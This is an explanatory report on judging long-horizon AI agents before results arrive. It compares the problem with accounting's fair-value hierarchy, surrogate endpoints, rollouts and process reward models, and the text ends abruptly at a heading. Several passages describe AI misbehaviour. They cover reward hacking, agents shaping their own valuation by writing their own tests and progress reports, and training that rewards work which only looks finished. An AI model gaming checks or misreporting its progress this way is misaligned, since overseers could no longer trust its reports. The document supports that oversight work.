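# Judging long-horizon AI agents before their results are known

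## Why late results make long agent tasks hard to judge

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop that lets it use tools, see the results and choose its next action. Businesses and laboratories increasingly give agents long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps and whose value becomes clear only at the end or long afterward. The people who oversee an agent usually have to decide whether to accept its work, and sometimes whether to train it to do more of the same, before anyone knows how the work turned out. Accountants have spent much longer on a similar problem, which is how to value assets that nobody is trading.

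An agent might spend three weeks rebuilding a company's billing system. It reads the old code, moves the customer records to a new database, rewrites the rules that calculate invoices and switches the customers over. The company cares whether the new system then runs for a year without a costly failure, such as a month of wrong invoices. The result is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Some systems never get either number because the company retires them before the year is up, for example when it merges with a competitor and adopts that company's software.

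Suppose that after one week the agent has copied the customer records and written half of the invoice rules. That condition of the work, at a time when its result is still unknown, is an intermediate state, and a point at which somebody stops to value it is a checkpoint. A value estimate is the expected final result given the current intermediate state. Since the result here can only be 1 or 0, the estimate is simply a probability:

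V(s) = E[R | s] = P(R = 1 | s)

where s is the intermediate state and R is the result. An estimate of 0.7 means that, of 100 billing systems in the same state, about 70 would get through their year. The overseer has one system, though, and an estimate made after week one meets its result 54 weeks later. Even then a failure would not show that 0.7 was wrong, since 30 systems in 100 should fail at that value. Earlier checks help only so far. If the agent has mishandled the renewal of annual subscriptions, every test may pass on the day of the switch and the first wrong invoice may go out eleven months later.

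### Late, absent and muddied results

A result can arrive late, never arrive, or be partly due to causes other than the agent's work. These three problems are worth distinguishing because an overseer can respond to each differently.

Software maintenance mostly gives late results. When an agent fixes a bug in a shared code base, the tests run in minutes, but the fix is good only if it keeps working as other people change the code around it. Passing tests are weaker evidence of that than they seem. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, cites findings that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, came from weak tests or leaked training data. Results can also be late because the agent has to wait for other people. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026)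 describes an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. It gathers quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price and then waits three weeks for the goods. An overseer can wait for a late result, but the agent keeps working in the meantime. If the billing agent rebuilds forty other systems that year, it may repeat the renewal mistake in all forty before the first one fails.

A research programme may never produce a clear result. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent which of five directions to pursue and follows its advice. Nobody will learn what the other four would have yielded, and the chosen one may run out of money or end inconclusively. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, also uses the choice of a research direction as its example of work where success is ill-defined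 or slow to confirm.

Policy forecasts can usually be compared with a result, but other events also affect that result. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by the research group behind the AI research assistant Elicit, mentions predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines. Suppose an agent predicts that a vaccination programme will cut hospital admissions by a fifth over ten years. The government adopts the programme and admissions fall by a quarter, but during those ten years a new drug also comes out and hospitals change how they record admissions. The agent may have been right about the vaccine, or it may have been wrong and lucky. To tell which, one would need to estimate what admissions would have been without the programme.

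The billing system's result ordinarily arrives a year late. If the company retires the system in month seven, there is no result. If the company's own engineers rewrite the tax rules in month four and wrong invoices go out in month five, the result is 0, which is poor evidence about the agent's work.

### How long agents now work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives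 the agent a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's latest measurements, published in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can handle jobs that would take a person about a working week. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

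These hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, but on real jobs they may spend days waiting for an approval or a delivery. So the billing agent's three calendar weeks don't mean it has a three-week time horizon.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more,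 and Faisal notes that the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates.

For an overseer, the choice of tasks matters more than the error bars. A benchmark has to show quickly which agents succeeded, so METR built its main suite from self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR describes these tasks as much "cleaner" than real economic work and reports that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole rather than by an automatic check. The November report added a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Even so, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" on that task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

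Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough at best, because they compare extrapolated benchmark scores with company data from quite different kinds of work. It is easier to believe the more general claim that METR's chart overstates performance on real work, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

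So the headline trend comes from work whose results arrive at once, and it is weak evidence about work like the billing system, whose results arrive later. The trend also makes the delay a bigger problem. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can handle grows roughly tenfold in a year. By the time the billing system has run for a year, the company has probably replaced the agent that built it, so the result applies to an obsolete model.

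### Supervising results and supervising steps

Late results are a problem for anyone who buys an agent's work, and a bigger problem for anyone who trains the agent. In reinforcement learning, the training process assigns a number, called a reward, to what the agent did. It then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which the agent picks its next action, so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. If the reward takes a year to arrive, the training process can't use it to adjust the policy until then.

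Outcome-based supervision means training or judging an agent by the results of its work. For the billing agent, the developer would let the system run for its year and then score the agent 1 or 0. Process-based supervision means training or judging the agent by its individual steps, regardless of the results. An experienced engineer might mark the agent down for moving customer records without a backup, even if the move went smoothly.

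Outcomes arrive late, and they also reduce thousands of actions to a single number, which gives little indication of which actions deserved the credit. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety and security, adds that this credit assignment problem is worse for safety, because an agent can complete a task while taking unnecessary risks that standard success metrics don't penalise. Chen and colleagues found in every branch of the literature they covered that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, and that researchers respond by creating signals for the individual steps.

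Ought made the general case for process in 2022. It described a spectrum of machine learning systems. At the process end, people break the task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. At the outcome end, developers optimise the whole system on its final results and need not understand the parts. Ought first argued that process-based systems are useful where outcome data is scarce. For multi-decade forecasts, policy decisions or alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), gathering that data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", but people can still use a method that relies on sound steps. People already trust some work on these grounds. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the deployment plan and the modules, though they had not seen very similar telescopes deploy before.

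Ought's second argument was about safety. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they optimise a proxy, and corrupting the proxy will eventually be easier for a sufficiently capable system than doing the work. Ought argued that process-based supervision removes that incentive because the system is not rewarded for the final measurement.

The usefulness argument holds only if, as Ought acknowledges, somebody can reduce the long task to short ones that make sense on their own. Parts of the billing job divide up well. An engineer can check today that the new database holds every customer record. It is harder to judge whether a design will be easy to change next spring, because the engineer's opinion is itself a forecast. Process-based supervision also depends on outcomes from earlier projects. Engineers trust a telescope's modules largely because they have tested them and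 seen comparable parts succeed and fail. This dependence weakens Ought's argument most in alignment research, where Ought most wanted to use it. People have far less experience of which steps work there than in billing software, so an overseer who approves a step may be expressing little more than taste.

Ought also conceded that end-to-end optimisation can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it has mostly prevailed in the history of machine learning. The essay reported no original experiments, but researchers have since run several that compare the two kinds of supervision.

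Ought expected most practical systems to fall somewhere between the extremes. In its example of an AI business adviser, developers could train the adviser to imitate actions that a human supervisor approves before seeing their results, then use predicted long-term metrics to choose among the actions that look about equally good. Those predictions are value estimates, and someone has to make them and be accountable for them before the results are known.

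### What accountants do without a market price

Accountants do this routinely. A share in a listed company is easy to value because people trade identical shares every day. A private contract to supply electricity for twenty years has no such price, and neither does a derivative that a bank has tailored to one client. The owner still needs a figure, because it has to publish accounts or tell investors what their stake in a fund is worth. So it values the asset with a model, which is called mark-to-model, and the resulting figure is called a mark. A simple model forecasts the cash that the asset will bring in and discounts it, counting a dollar due in ten years as worth less than a dollar today. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A contract that should pay $1 million a year for twenty years is valued at about $9.8 million with a discount rate of 8% and about $12.5 million with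 5%, and there is no market price to show which is right.

The half-built billing system is much like that contract. Its payoff lies in the future and nobody will quote a price for it today, so an overseer who needs a number must estimate it from assumptions about how such systems usually fare. Accountants have had to learn which assumptions to trust, and their rules include a fair value hierarchy that ranks the inputs to a valuation by how directly they can be observed. Even honest valuations can go wrong. People may read a precise figure as a price the owner could get tomorrow, when there may be no buyer. Models that work in ordinary conditions can also fail under stress, as happened to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, when the Russian financial crisis pushed bond prices out of line for longer than its models had allowed for.

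A trained agent can influence its own valuation, which an electricity contract cannot do, and this difference affects everything an overseer might borrow from the comparison. In this respect the agent can resemble the managers who hold the contract, who may inflate its value, particularly if their bonuses depend on the mark. Much accounting regulation exists because some managers have committed fraud that way. If an agent's developer uses value estimates as rewards, reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever raised the estimates, including work that looks finished at a checkpoint and fails in month eleven. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to deceive. The agent also produces much of the evidence the overseer will consult, since the billing agent may write both the tests and the progress report. Reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designers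 did not want, is common enough that METR screens its benchmark runs for it, with automatic flags and then several human reviewers, before it publishes a time horizon. Those benchmark tasks have checkable answers, so a reviewer can still go back and see whether the agent solved the problem.

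## Sorting intermediate states by the evidence for their value

An overseer who looks at the billing system after one week has evidence of uneven quality. A program can compare the old and new databases and count the missing records. The company may know how a few similar projects ended. An engineer may think the design looks sound. Before combining these into a value estimate, the overseer needs to know how much the estimate depends on each one, and accountants have detailed rules for that.

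### The fair value hierarchy

The main standards for measuring fair value are ASC 820 in the United States and IFRS 13 in Europe and many other countries. Both define fair value as the price the owner would receive for the asset in an orderly sale on the valuation date. They sort the prices and assumptions used in a valuation, called inputs, into three levels.

- Level 1 inputs are quoted prices in active markets for identical assets, such as the closing price of a listed share. If such a price exists, the company has to use it and, with narrow exceptions, may not adjust it.
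- Level 2 inputs are other observable data. They include prices of similar assets, prices of identical assets in markets with little trading, and interest rates.
- Level 3 inputs are unobservable. The company develops them from the best information it has, which can include its own data, but they must reflect the assumptions that buyers would make, including assumptions about risk.

Whatever method a company uses, it must rely on observable inputs as far as possible and on unobservable ones as little as possible.

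The levels rank a valuation's inputs rather than its method, so the same cash-flow model can produce a Level 2 mark for one asset and a Level 3 mark for another. When a valuation mixes inputs, the whole mark takes the level of the lowest-ranked input that is significant to it. Deloitte's *10.5 Fair Value Hierarchy* reproduces the American rule, which is the same. If the owner of the twenty-year electricity contract can look up prices for the next five years of deliveries but has to guess the other fifteen, the mark is Level 3, however good the five years of prices are. A company also can't raise the level by buying a valuation from somebody else. In 2015 the committee that interprets the international standards concluded that the level of a third party's price depends on the inputs the third party used.

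A company with Level 3 marks must disclose more about them. Under IFRS 13 it must give figures for the significant unobservable inputs, describe its valuation methods, and explain how the marks would change if the inputs did. For financial assets, if another reasonable assumption would change the value significantly, the company must disclose by how much. For example, the owner of the electricity contract might have to disclose how far the contract's value would fall at a discount rate of 8% instead of 5%. The company must also reconcile the opening and closing balances, separating gains and losses from purchases, sales and transfers between levels. Deloitte's *11.2 Fair Value Disclosures Requirements* describes the American rules, which require public companies to give the range and weighted average of their unobservable inputs.

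Level 3 assets are a small part of what banks own, but they can be large compared with a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. According to the ECB's *Supervisory Banking Statistics, First quarter 2026* (2026), the large euro-area banks it supervises held €285 billion of Level 3 assets, which was 0.99% of their total assets and about 15% more than a year earlier. Bischof, Haselmann and Tröger (2022), in *Monitoring Complex Financial Instruments in Banks’ Balance Sheets*, examined 251 euro-area banks from 2015 to 2021. At the median bank, Level 3 assets equalled 6.4% of core capital, but at the 90th percentile they equalled 48.9%. If a bank like that had valued these assets 20% too high, correcting the error would use up about a tenth of its core capital.

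Investors seem to trust Level 3 values less than Level 2 values. In studies that Bischof and colleagues reviewed, investors discounted Level 3 values by roughly 30–40% when pricing bank shares, but hardly discounted Level 2 values. Disclosures have not removed this doubt. Only about half of the German banks the researchers sampled gave fully detailed Level 3 disclosures. Banks also used different inputs for the same class of instrument, and readers could not tell whether the banks' assets differed or only their assumptions.

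### An equivalent for agent work

The following three categories, which rank the evidence about an agent's unfinished work, are original to this report. No accounting body or AI standard uses this ranking.

- **Direct check:** somebody other than the agent can test now whether the work has the property that matters.
- **Comparable projects:** the overseer knows how closely similar work turned out after it had reached the same point.
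- **Unobservable judgement:** the overseer has neither, and relies on an opinion about how the work will turn out.

The billing project offers all three.

| Point in the project | What the overseer wants to know | Best evidence at that point | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day three: the agent has read the old code | Did it find every billing rule? | An engineer's opinion of the agent's list | Unobservable judgement |
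| End of week one: the agent has copied the records | Does the new database hold every customer record? | A record-by-record comparison with the old database | Direct check |
| End of week two: the agent has written all the invoice rules | Do the rules reproduce correct invoices? | Last year's invoices, recalculated and compared with those the company sent | Direct check |
| End of week three: the customers have moved over | Will the system get through its year? | The record of similar systems after their switch | Comparable projects |
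| End of week three: the design is complete | Will it be easy to change next spring? | An engineer's opinion | Unobservable judgement |

The accountants' preference for observable inputs is useful here because an overseer can often replace an opinion with a check by doing a little more work. On day three nobody can be sure that the agent found every rule, but recalculating old invoices at the end of week two will expose many of the rules it missed. If the overseer recalculates only last month's invoices, few annual subscriptions will come up for renewal, and the mistake that would surface eleven months later may go unnoticed. A full year of invoices includes every customer's renewal, though it can't test for tax rules that the government has not yet written.

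Evidence from comparable projects is easy to overrate. Suppose the company has records of forty finished billing systems, all built by an older model. The overseer has to adjust their success rate for the new model, whose systems nobody has yet seen run for a year. In accounting, a significant adjustment based on an unobservable input turns a Level 2 mark into a Level 3 mark. By the same rule, the overseer's estimate is a judgement, even though it starts from forty real results. The rule about third-party prices also applies to a second AI model's assessment of the project, which is a direct check if the model recalculates the invoices but only an opinion if it relies on the agent's progress report.

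The comparison with accounting is weakest at the top of the ranking. A quoted share price settles a share's fair value, because fair value is by definition what the owner could get today, and today's valuation remains correct even if the price halves tomorrow. No direct check can settle the value of the billing system, because that depends on what happens over the next year. A perfect match between the databases shows only that the records are there. If the whole estimate takes the category of its weakest significant input, almost every estimate for a long-horizon task will be classed as a judgement, so it is more useful to sort the separate properties of the work than to give the project one label. Many independent traders set a share price, but the billing agent may have written its own tests, so a direct check has to come from someone else.

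Where an estimate still depends on judgement, the overseer can disclose the assumptions behind it, as accountants do. Suppose an engineer assumes a 10% chance that the tax rules will change during the year. The engineer gives the system a 75% chance of success if the rules stay the same and a 25% chance if they change, and so values it at 0.70. If the chance of a change were 30%, the estimate would fall to 0.60. Recording the assumption and both estimates takes a minute and lets the next reader see what to question. When the estimate later rises, the overseer can also record whether the agent passed a new check or the engineer simply became more optimistic. Changes of category need a reason too, since companies have sometimes moved assets between levels when it suited them.

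The categories also affect whether to supervise steps or results. When a step can be checked directly, an overseer can supervise the step alone, since a lost customer record is a fault whatever happens later. When only judgement is available, supervising steps rewards the agent for agreeing with the judge, and nobody will know whether the judge was right until results arrive.

### When an early measurement can replace a late result

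Overseers will often want to go further and use an early measurement in place of the result. For example, if systems that pass the invoice test nearly always survive their year, an overseer may want to rely on the test instead of waiting for the year to end. An early measurement used this way is called a surrogate. Medical researchers use surrogates to avoid waiting years to count deaths, and economists use them to avoid waiting decades to measure lifetime earnings.

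In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known condition for a valid surrogate. Once the surrogate is known, also knowing the treatment must not help predict the result. In the billing case, the "treatment" might be using an agent instead of human engineers. The invoice test meets Prentice's condition for that comparison if, among systems that started out alike and got the same score on the test, those built by the agent survive as often as those built by the engineers. If the agent's systems fail more often, the choice of builder affects survival in some way the test does not pick up.

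*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates two requirements within this condition. The treatment's whole effect on the result must pass through the surrogate, and no hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the result. For example, companies with simple price lists probably pass the invoice test sooner and have quieter years. If the overseer doesn't record how complicated the price lists are, the test will look like a better predictor than it is, and an agent that raises its test score will improve survival by less than the past data suggest.

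A single measurement rarely captures every way in which a treatment can affect a result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combined several. Their index is the expected long-term result given all the early measurements:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the long-term result, S is the set of early measurements and X is what the researcher knew about each case beforehand. The researcher first estimates this relationship from older data that include both the early measurements and the results, then uses it to predict the result of each case in a new experiment where the early measurements have arrived but the results have not. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups. The formula has the same form as the value estimate V(s), with S and X together describing the intermediate state.

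*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The treatment in the new experiment must be as good as randomly assigned among cases with the same background. Prentice's condition must hold for the early measurements taken together. The third assumption, comparability, is that the relationship between early measurements and results is the same in the old data as in the new experiment.

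The method has worked where researchers could check it against real results. Athey and colleagues applied it to a California job-training experiment with nine years of data. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to predict a company's revenue over eighteen months. After the first month, the effect estimated from the index was indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue. The early figures were useful as inputs to a prediction but were poor goals in themselves, since choosing whom to treat by early revenue alone did no detectably better than the company's existing policy.

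*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies estimate long-run effects, found that practitioners also use "surrogate index" loosely, for any function of short-run effects that they treat as a long-run estimate. The simplest version is the short-run effect on a metric, often measured over seven days, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. An overseer who assumes that each extra point on a test suite adds a fixed amount to reliability is doing the same thing.

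The standard warning comes from heart medicine. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their hearts produce frequent extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors had reason to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo, only in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, against 16 on placebo.

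The result had got worse even though the surrogate had improved. Having few extra heartbeats was a good sign in untreated patients, but it didn't indicate the same risk in patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, because the drug also affected the risk of death in other ways. An index built from untreated patients would have predicted that the drugs saved lives. A later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors wrongly extended the finding to heart conditions not covered by the trial.

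Comparability is probably the hardest assumption to defend for agent work. The old data usually come from human engineers or earlier models. If a developer has since trained a new model to pass the invoice test, a high score may no longer indicate a sound system, as it did for the engineers' work.

### Partial credit and its limits

Some benchmarks give partial credit on long tasks because, when most agents fail, a pass/fail score can't distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that barely started. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark that simulates a small software firm, divides each task into checkpoints worth points. An agent that completes the task gets full marks. Otherwise, its score is half the fraction of points it earned, so four points out of five give a score of 40%. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers. It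 breaks each paper down into small requirements, grades each one as met or not met, and combines the grades in a weighted average.

The designers chose these weights to reflect progress or importance, and did not estimate them from how finished work turned out. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance of success, and an overseer can't use it as a value estimate. Adding up credit for separate checks is also often misleading, because one failure can ruin the whole result. If the billing agent passes nineteen of twenty equally weighted checks and fails the one for annual renewals, it earns 95% of the credit for a system that will probably send out wrong invoices.

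Developers can also use partial credit in training. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, wrote programs that check pieces of an agent's work separately from its final answer. One program checks whether evidence comes from the source, another reruns tests on code and another checks arithmetic. The reward is a weighted sum:

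reward = w × score for the final answer + (1 − w) × score for the checks

where w is between 0 and 1. The programs do not estimate whether the agent will eventually succeed. Xu and colleagues state plainly that a passed check establishes only the property it tests and does not make the final answer correct.

A passed check also shows only that the work was sound when the check was run. The customer records may be complete at the end of week one, but the agent may damage them in week two by changing the date format. The overseer of the billing project should therefore rerun the early checks after each later stage, which takes little effort when a program does the checking. Accountants revalue assets at each reporting date for a similar reason.

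Different checks can also miss the same problem. Chen and colleagues warn that developers may train and evaluate agents with signals that share assumptions about what counts as progress. If a developer trains the billing agent on one month of invoices and the overseer also tests it on one month, both will miss the annual renewals, and their agreement will look like evidence that the agent works. More checks of the same kind would not help. The overseer needs a check based on the result the company cares about, such as the full year of invoices, and eventually needs to compare its test results with how long the systems kept working.

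## Estimating what unfinished work is worth

After sorting the evidence, an overseer still has to turn it into a number. Suppose 16 of the company's 40 earlier billing systems got through their year. Before the agent has done anything, a reasonable estimate of the new project's chance of doing the same is 0.40. As the work proceeds, the overseer wants to know how much to change that estimate and which of the agent's actions caused the change.

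### State values, action values and advantages

Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for each of these. Both depend on the agent's policy, π, because the result depends on how the agent continues.

V(s) = E[R | s, then follow π]

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, take action a, then follow π]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The state value, V, is the value estimate from the earlier sections with the policy made explicit. The action value, Q, is the expected result if the agent takes a particular action now and continues as usual afterward. The advantage, A, is how much better or worse that action is than the agent's average choice in the same state.

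At the end of week two, the billing agent has written the code. It can recalculate last year's invoices as a check before moving the customers over, or it can move them immediately. Suppose the system completes its year successfully 75% of the time after the check and 50% of the time without it, and that the agent runs the check in 40% of cases. Then V = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60. Running the check has an advantage of +0.15, and skipping it has one of −0.10. A careless action in an easy project may still have a high Q, so the advantage is the better guide to whether the agent chose well.

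The same half-written code is worth more if a stronger model will finish it. Its estimated value therefore depends on which model continues the work, and the overseer needs a new estimate if the company changes models halfway.

### Running the task forward

The most direct way to estimate a value is with rollouts, which are runs of the task continued from a given state to see how they end. The overseer copies the billing project at the end of week two into an isolated environment and lets the agent finish the job there 20 times. After each run, a program simulates a year of operation in which invented customers subscribe, renew and cancel. If 12 of the 20 systems get through the simulated year, the estimate is 12/20 = 0.60. Its standard error is

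√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20) ≈ 0.11

so a 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.81 and still just includes the 0.40 that the project started with. Halving the standard error would take 80 rollouts.

The same runs give rough action values. If the agent ran the invoice check in 8 of them and 6 of those succeeded, Q for the check is 0.75. If it skipped the check in the other 12 and 6 of those succeeded, Q for skipping is 0.50. The gap of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.21, so 20 runs are enough for a rough state value but too few to show that the check helps.

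Researchers usually avoid running fresh rollouts for every decision by training a process reward model, which scores each step of an agent's work. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, did this for ALFWorld, a text game in which agents do household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. After the agent had played the games many times, a program grouped the attempts that took the same action in the same state and averaged their results to estimate Q. Choudhury then trained a model to predict those averages, so that it could also score states that no attempt had reached.

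Some researchers use a cruder label that gives an action the value 1 if any rollout from it succeeds. With 16 rollouts, an action whose rollouts succeed only 10% of the time gets a 1 about 81% of the time. The label shows only that success is possible, and an overseer needs to know much more than that about a billing system.

The standard error covers only the sampling error from using 20 runs. It does not cover errors in the simulated year of operation, which depends on someone's assumptions about customers, renewals and tax rules. If the simulator leaves out a fault that would ruin a quarter of the systems that pass, the true value is 0.45, but 2,000 rollouts would still give about 0.60, with a smaller standard error. In the terms of the previous section, the estimate remains a judgement however many rollouts go into it, because it depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

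Rollouts also require a state that somebody can copy. As Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out, agents send emails and delete files, and nobody can undo those actions to try a different continuation. They propose calculating the advantage from the agent's own probabilities:

A(s, a) = c × log[π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, π is the model afterward, and c is a constant that reflects how strongly training kept π close to π₀. If training made an action more likely, its advantage is positive. The score needs no rollouts, and in tests it chose among several attempts at a task better than purpose-trained reward models did. However, the equation is exact only for a fully optimised policy, and it gives the advantage under the reward used in training. If that reward came from tests without annual renewals, the score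 will contain no information about renewals.

### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference learning avoids extra rollouts by using the estimate at the next checkpoint as a stand-in for the result. In its simplest form, the update is

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [V(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state and α, the learning rate, controls the size of the correction. The billing project started at 0.40 and reached 0.60 once the code was written. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the next project that starts the same way rises to 0.42. When a result finally arrives, it takes the place of V(s′).

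*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compares a model that learns from complete runs, which minimises (V(s) − R)², with one that learns by temporal differences, which minimises (V(s) − V(s′))². The second error can be calculated at the next checkpoint, which is useful when R takes a year to arrive. But if the company overvalues every system on the day of the switch, temporal-difference learning will pass the mistake back to the estimates for week two and week one. The estimates will then be consistent with each other but too high until some systems complete their year.

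*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with a process reward model for agents. Earlier process reward models mostly scored steps in mathematics, where a step is right or wrong. An agent's step often can't be judged that way, because an agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button. *AgentPRM* therefore scores each step for its promise (Q) and its progress (the advantage).

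In their tasks an action always leads to the same next state, and only the end of the task pays. The value of the current state therefore equals the action value of the previous step, and the advantage becomes the difference between two successive action values. If M is the model's score and Q̂ is the training label, the model minimises

L = L_promise + β × L_progress

L_promise = average of ½ × (M_t − Q̂_t)²

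L_progress = average of [(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

where t numbers the steps and β sets the weight of the progress term (Xi and colleagues used 1). Suppose the labels for two successive steps are 0.40 and 0.60, and the model scores them 0.50 and 0.55. Its promise errors are small, at 0.005 and 0.00125. It has nearly missed the improvement between the steps, though, and the progress term adds 0.0225.

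The method computes each action's label from temporal differences. It adds up the changes in estimate that follow the action, giving less weight to later ones, and adds the total to the previous step's score. The weights fall by only 5% a step before any discounting, so each label also reflects what happened well after the action. The last step's label is the actual result.

Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM on shopping in a simulated online store, moving objects around a grid world and crafting items from Minecraft recipes. A small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, proposed actions, and a search procedure kept the eight highest-scoring partial attempts and extended each in eight ways. With AgentPRM scoring the attempts, the agent succeeded on 76.0% of store tasks, compared with 57.0% using a model trained to score whole attempts and 54.5% using one that credited each step with the attempt's final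 result. The corresponding figures for crafting were 56.7%, 43.3% and 44.3%. In the grid world, AgentPRM led the better alternative by less than one point, which is negligible on 90 tasks. Results got worse when the researchers removed the progress term.

In the store, labels from rollouts required 1.9 times as many tokens as temporal differences and led to 70.5% success, against 76.0%. But these were the crude labels that count any success as 1, so the comparison doesn't show that temporal differences beat a proper average. Every task also ended within 20 steps and returned its result at once. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can learn useful value estimates from plentiful results, but they didn't include results that take a year. The formula for progress also needs care outside such games. If the government changes a tax rule between two checkpoints, the billing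 system's value falls, and the fall counts against whatever the agent did just before.

### Asking a judge

The overseer can't use either method to value a research direction that nobody will pursue to a clear result, and has to ask a person or a model for an opinion instead.

Judging finished work well doesn't guarantee good judgement of unfinished work. Nikulkov tested reward models, which are trained to predict which of two complete responses people prefer. One with 4 billion parameters picked the better complete response 90.3% of the time, but only 50.4% of the time when given the first half of each response, about the same as chance. Nikulkov then trained the same model to predict its final score at every point in a response, and its accuracy on half-finished responses rose to 78.1%. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 88.9%. The scores only approximated the expected final score, but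 they became more accurate as the response went on.

For research, the best test of opinion is probably the benchmark in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measures whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. It has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

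They needed this filtering because, before discussion, other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident preferences, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. On the final benchmark, the researchers' estimated accuracy was 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the lowest-scoring model got about 41%. With 92 pairs, chance could plausibly explain any score between roughly 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did detectably better than guessing, and only narrowly.

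Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. In replies to readers of *TASTE*, an author qualified the comparison with humans, accepting that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

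The larger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. The 77% measures how often researchers agree about the clearest cases, and it would be just as high if they shared a mistaken view of what makes research succeed. From the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about empirical questions, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% to differences over how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Results could settle the empirical questions, but not how much weight novelty should get.

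Models do much better when they can see results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments on a fixed research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next round. On eight tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks test different skills, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an overseer should be slow to conclude that a model that succeeds at experiments can also reliably judge an untested research programme.

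### Paying for changes in value

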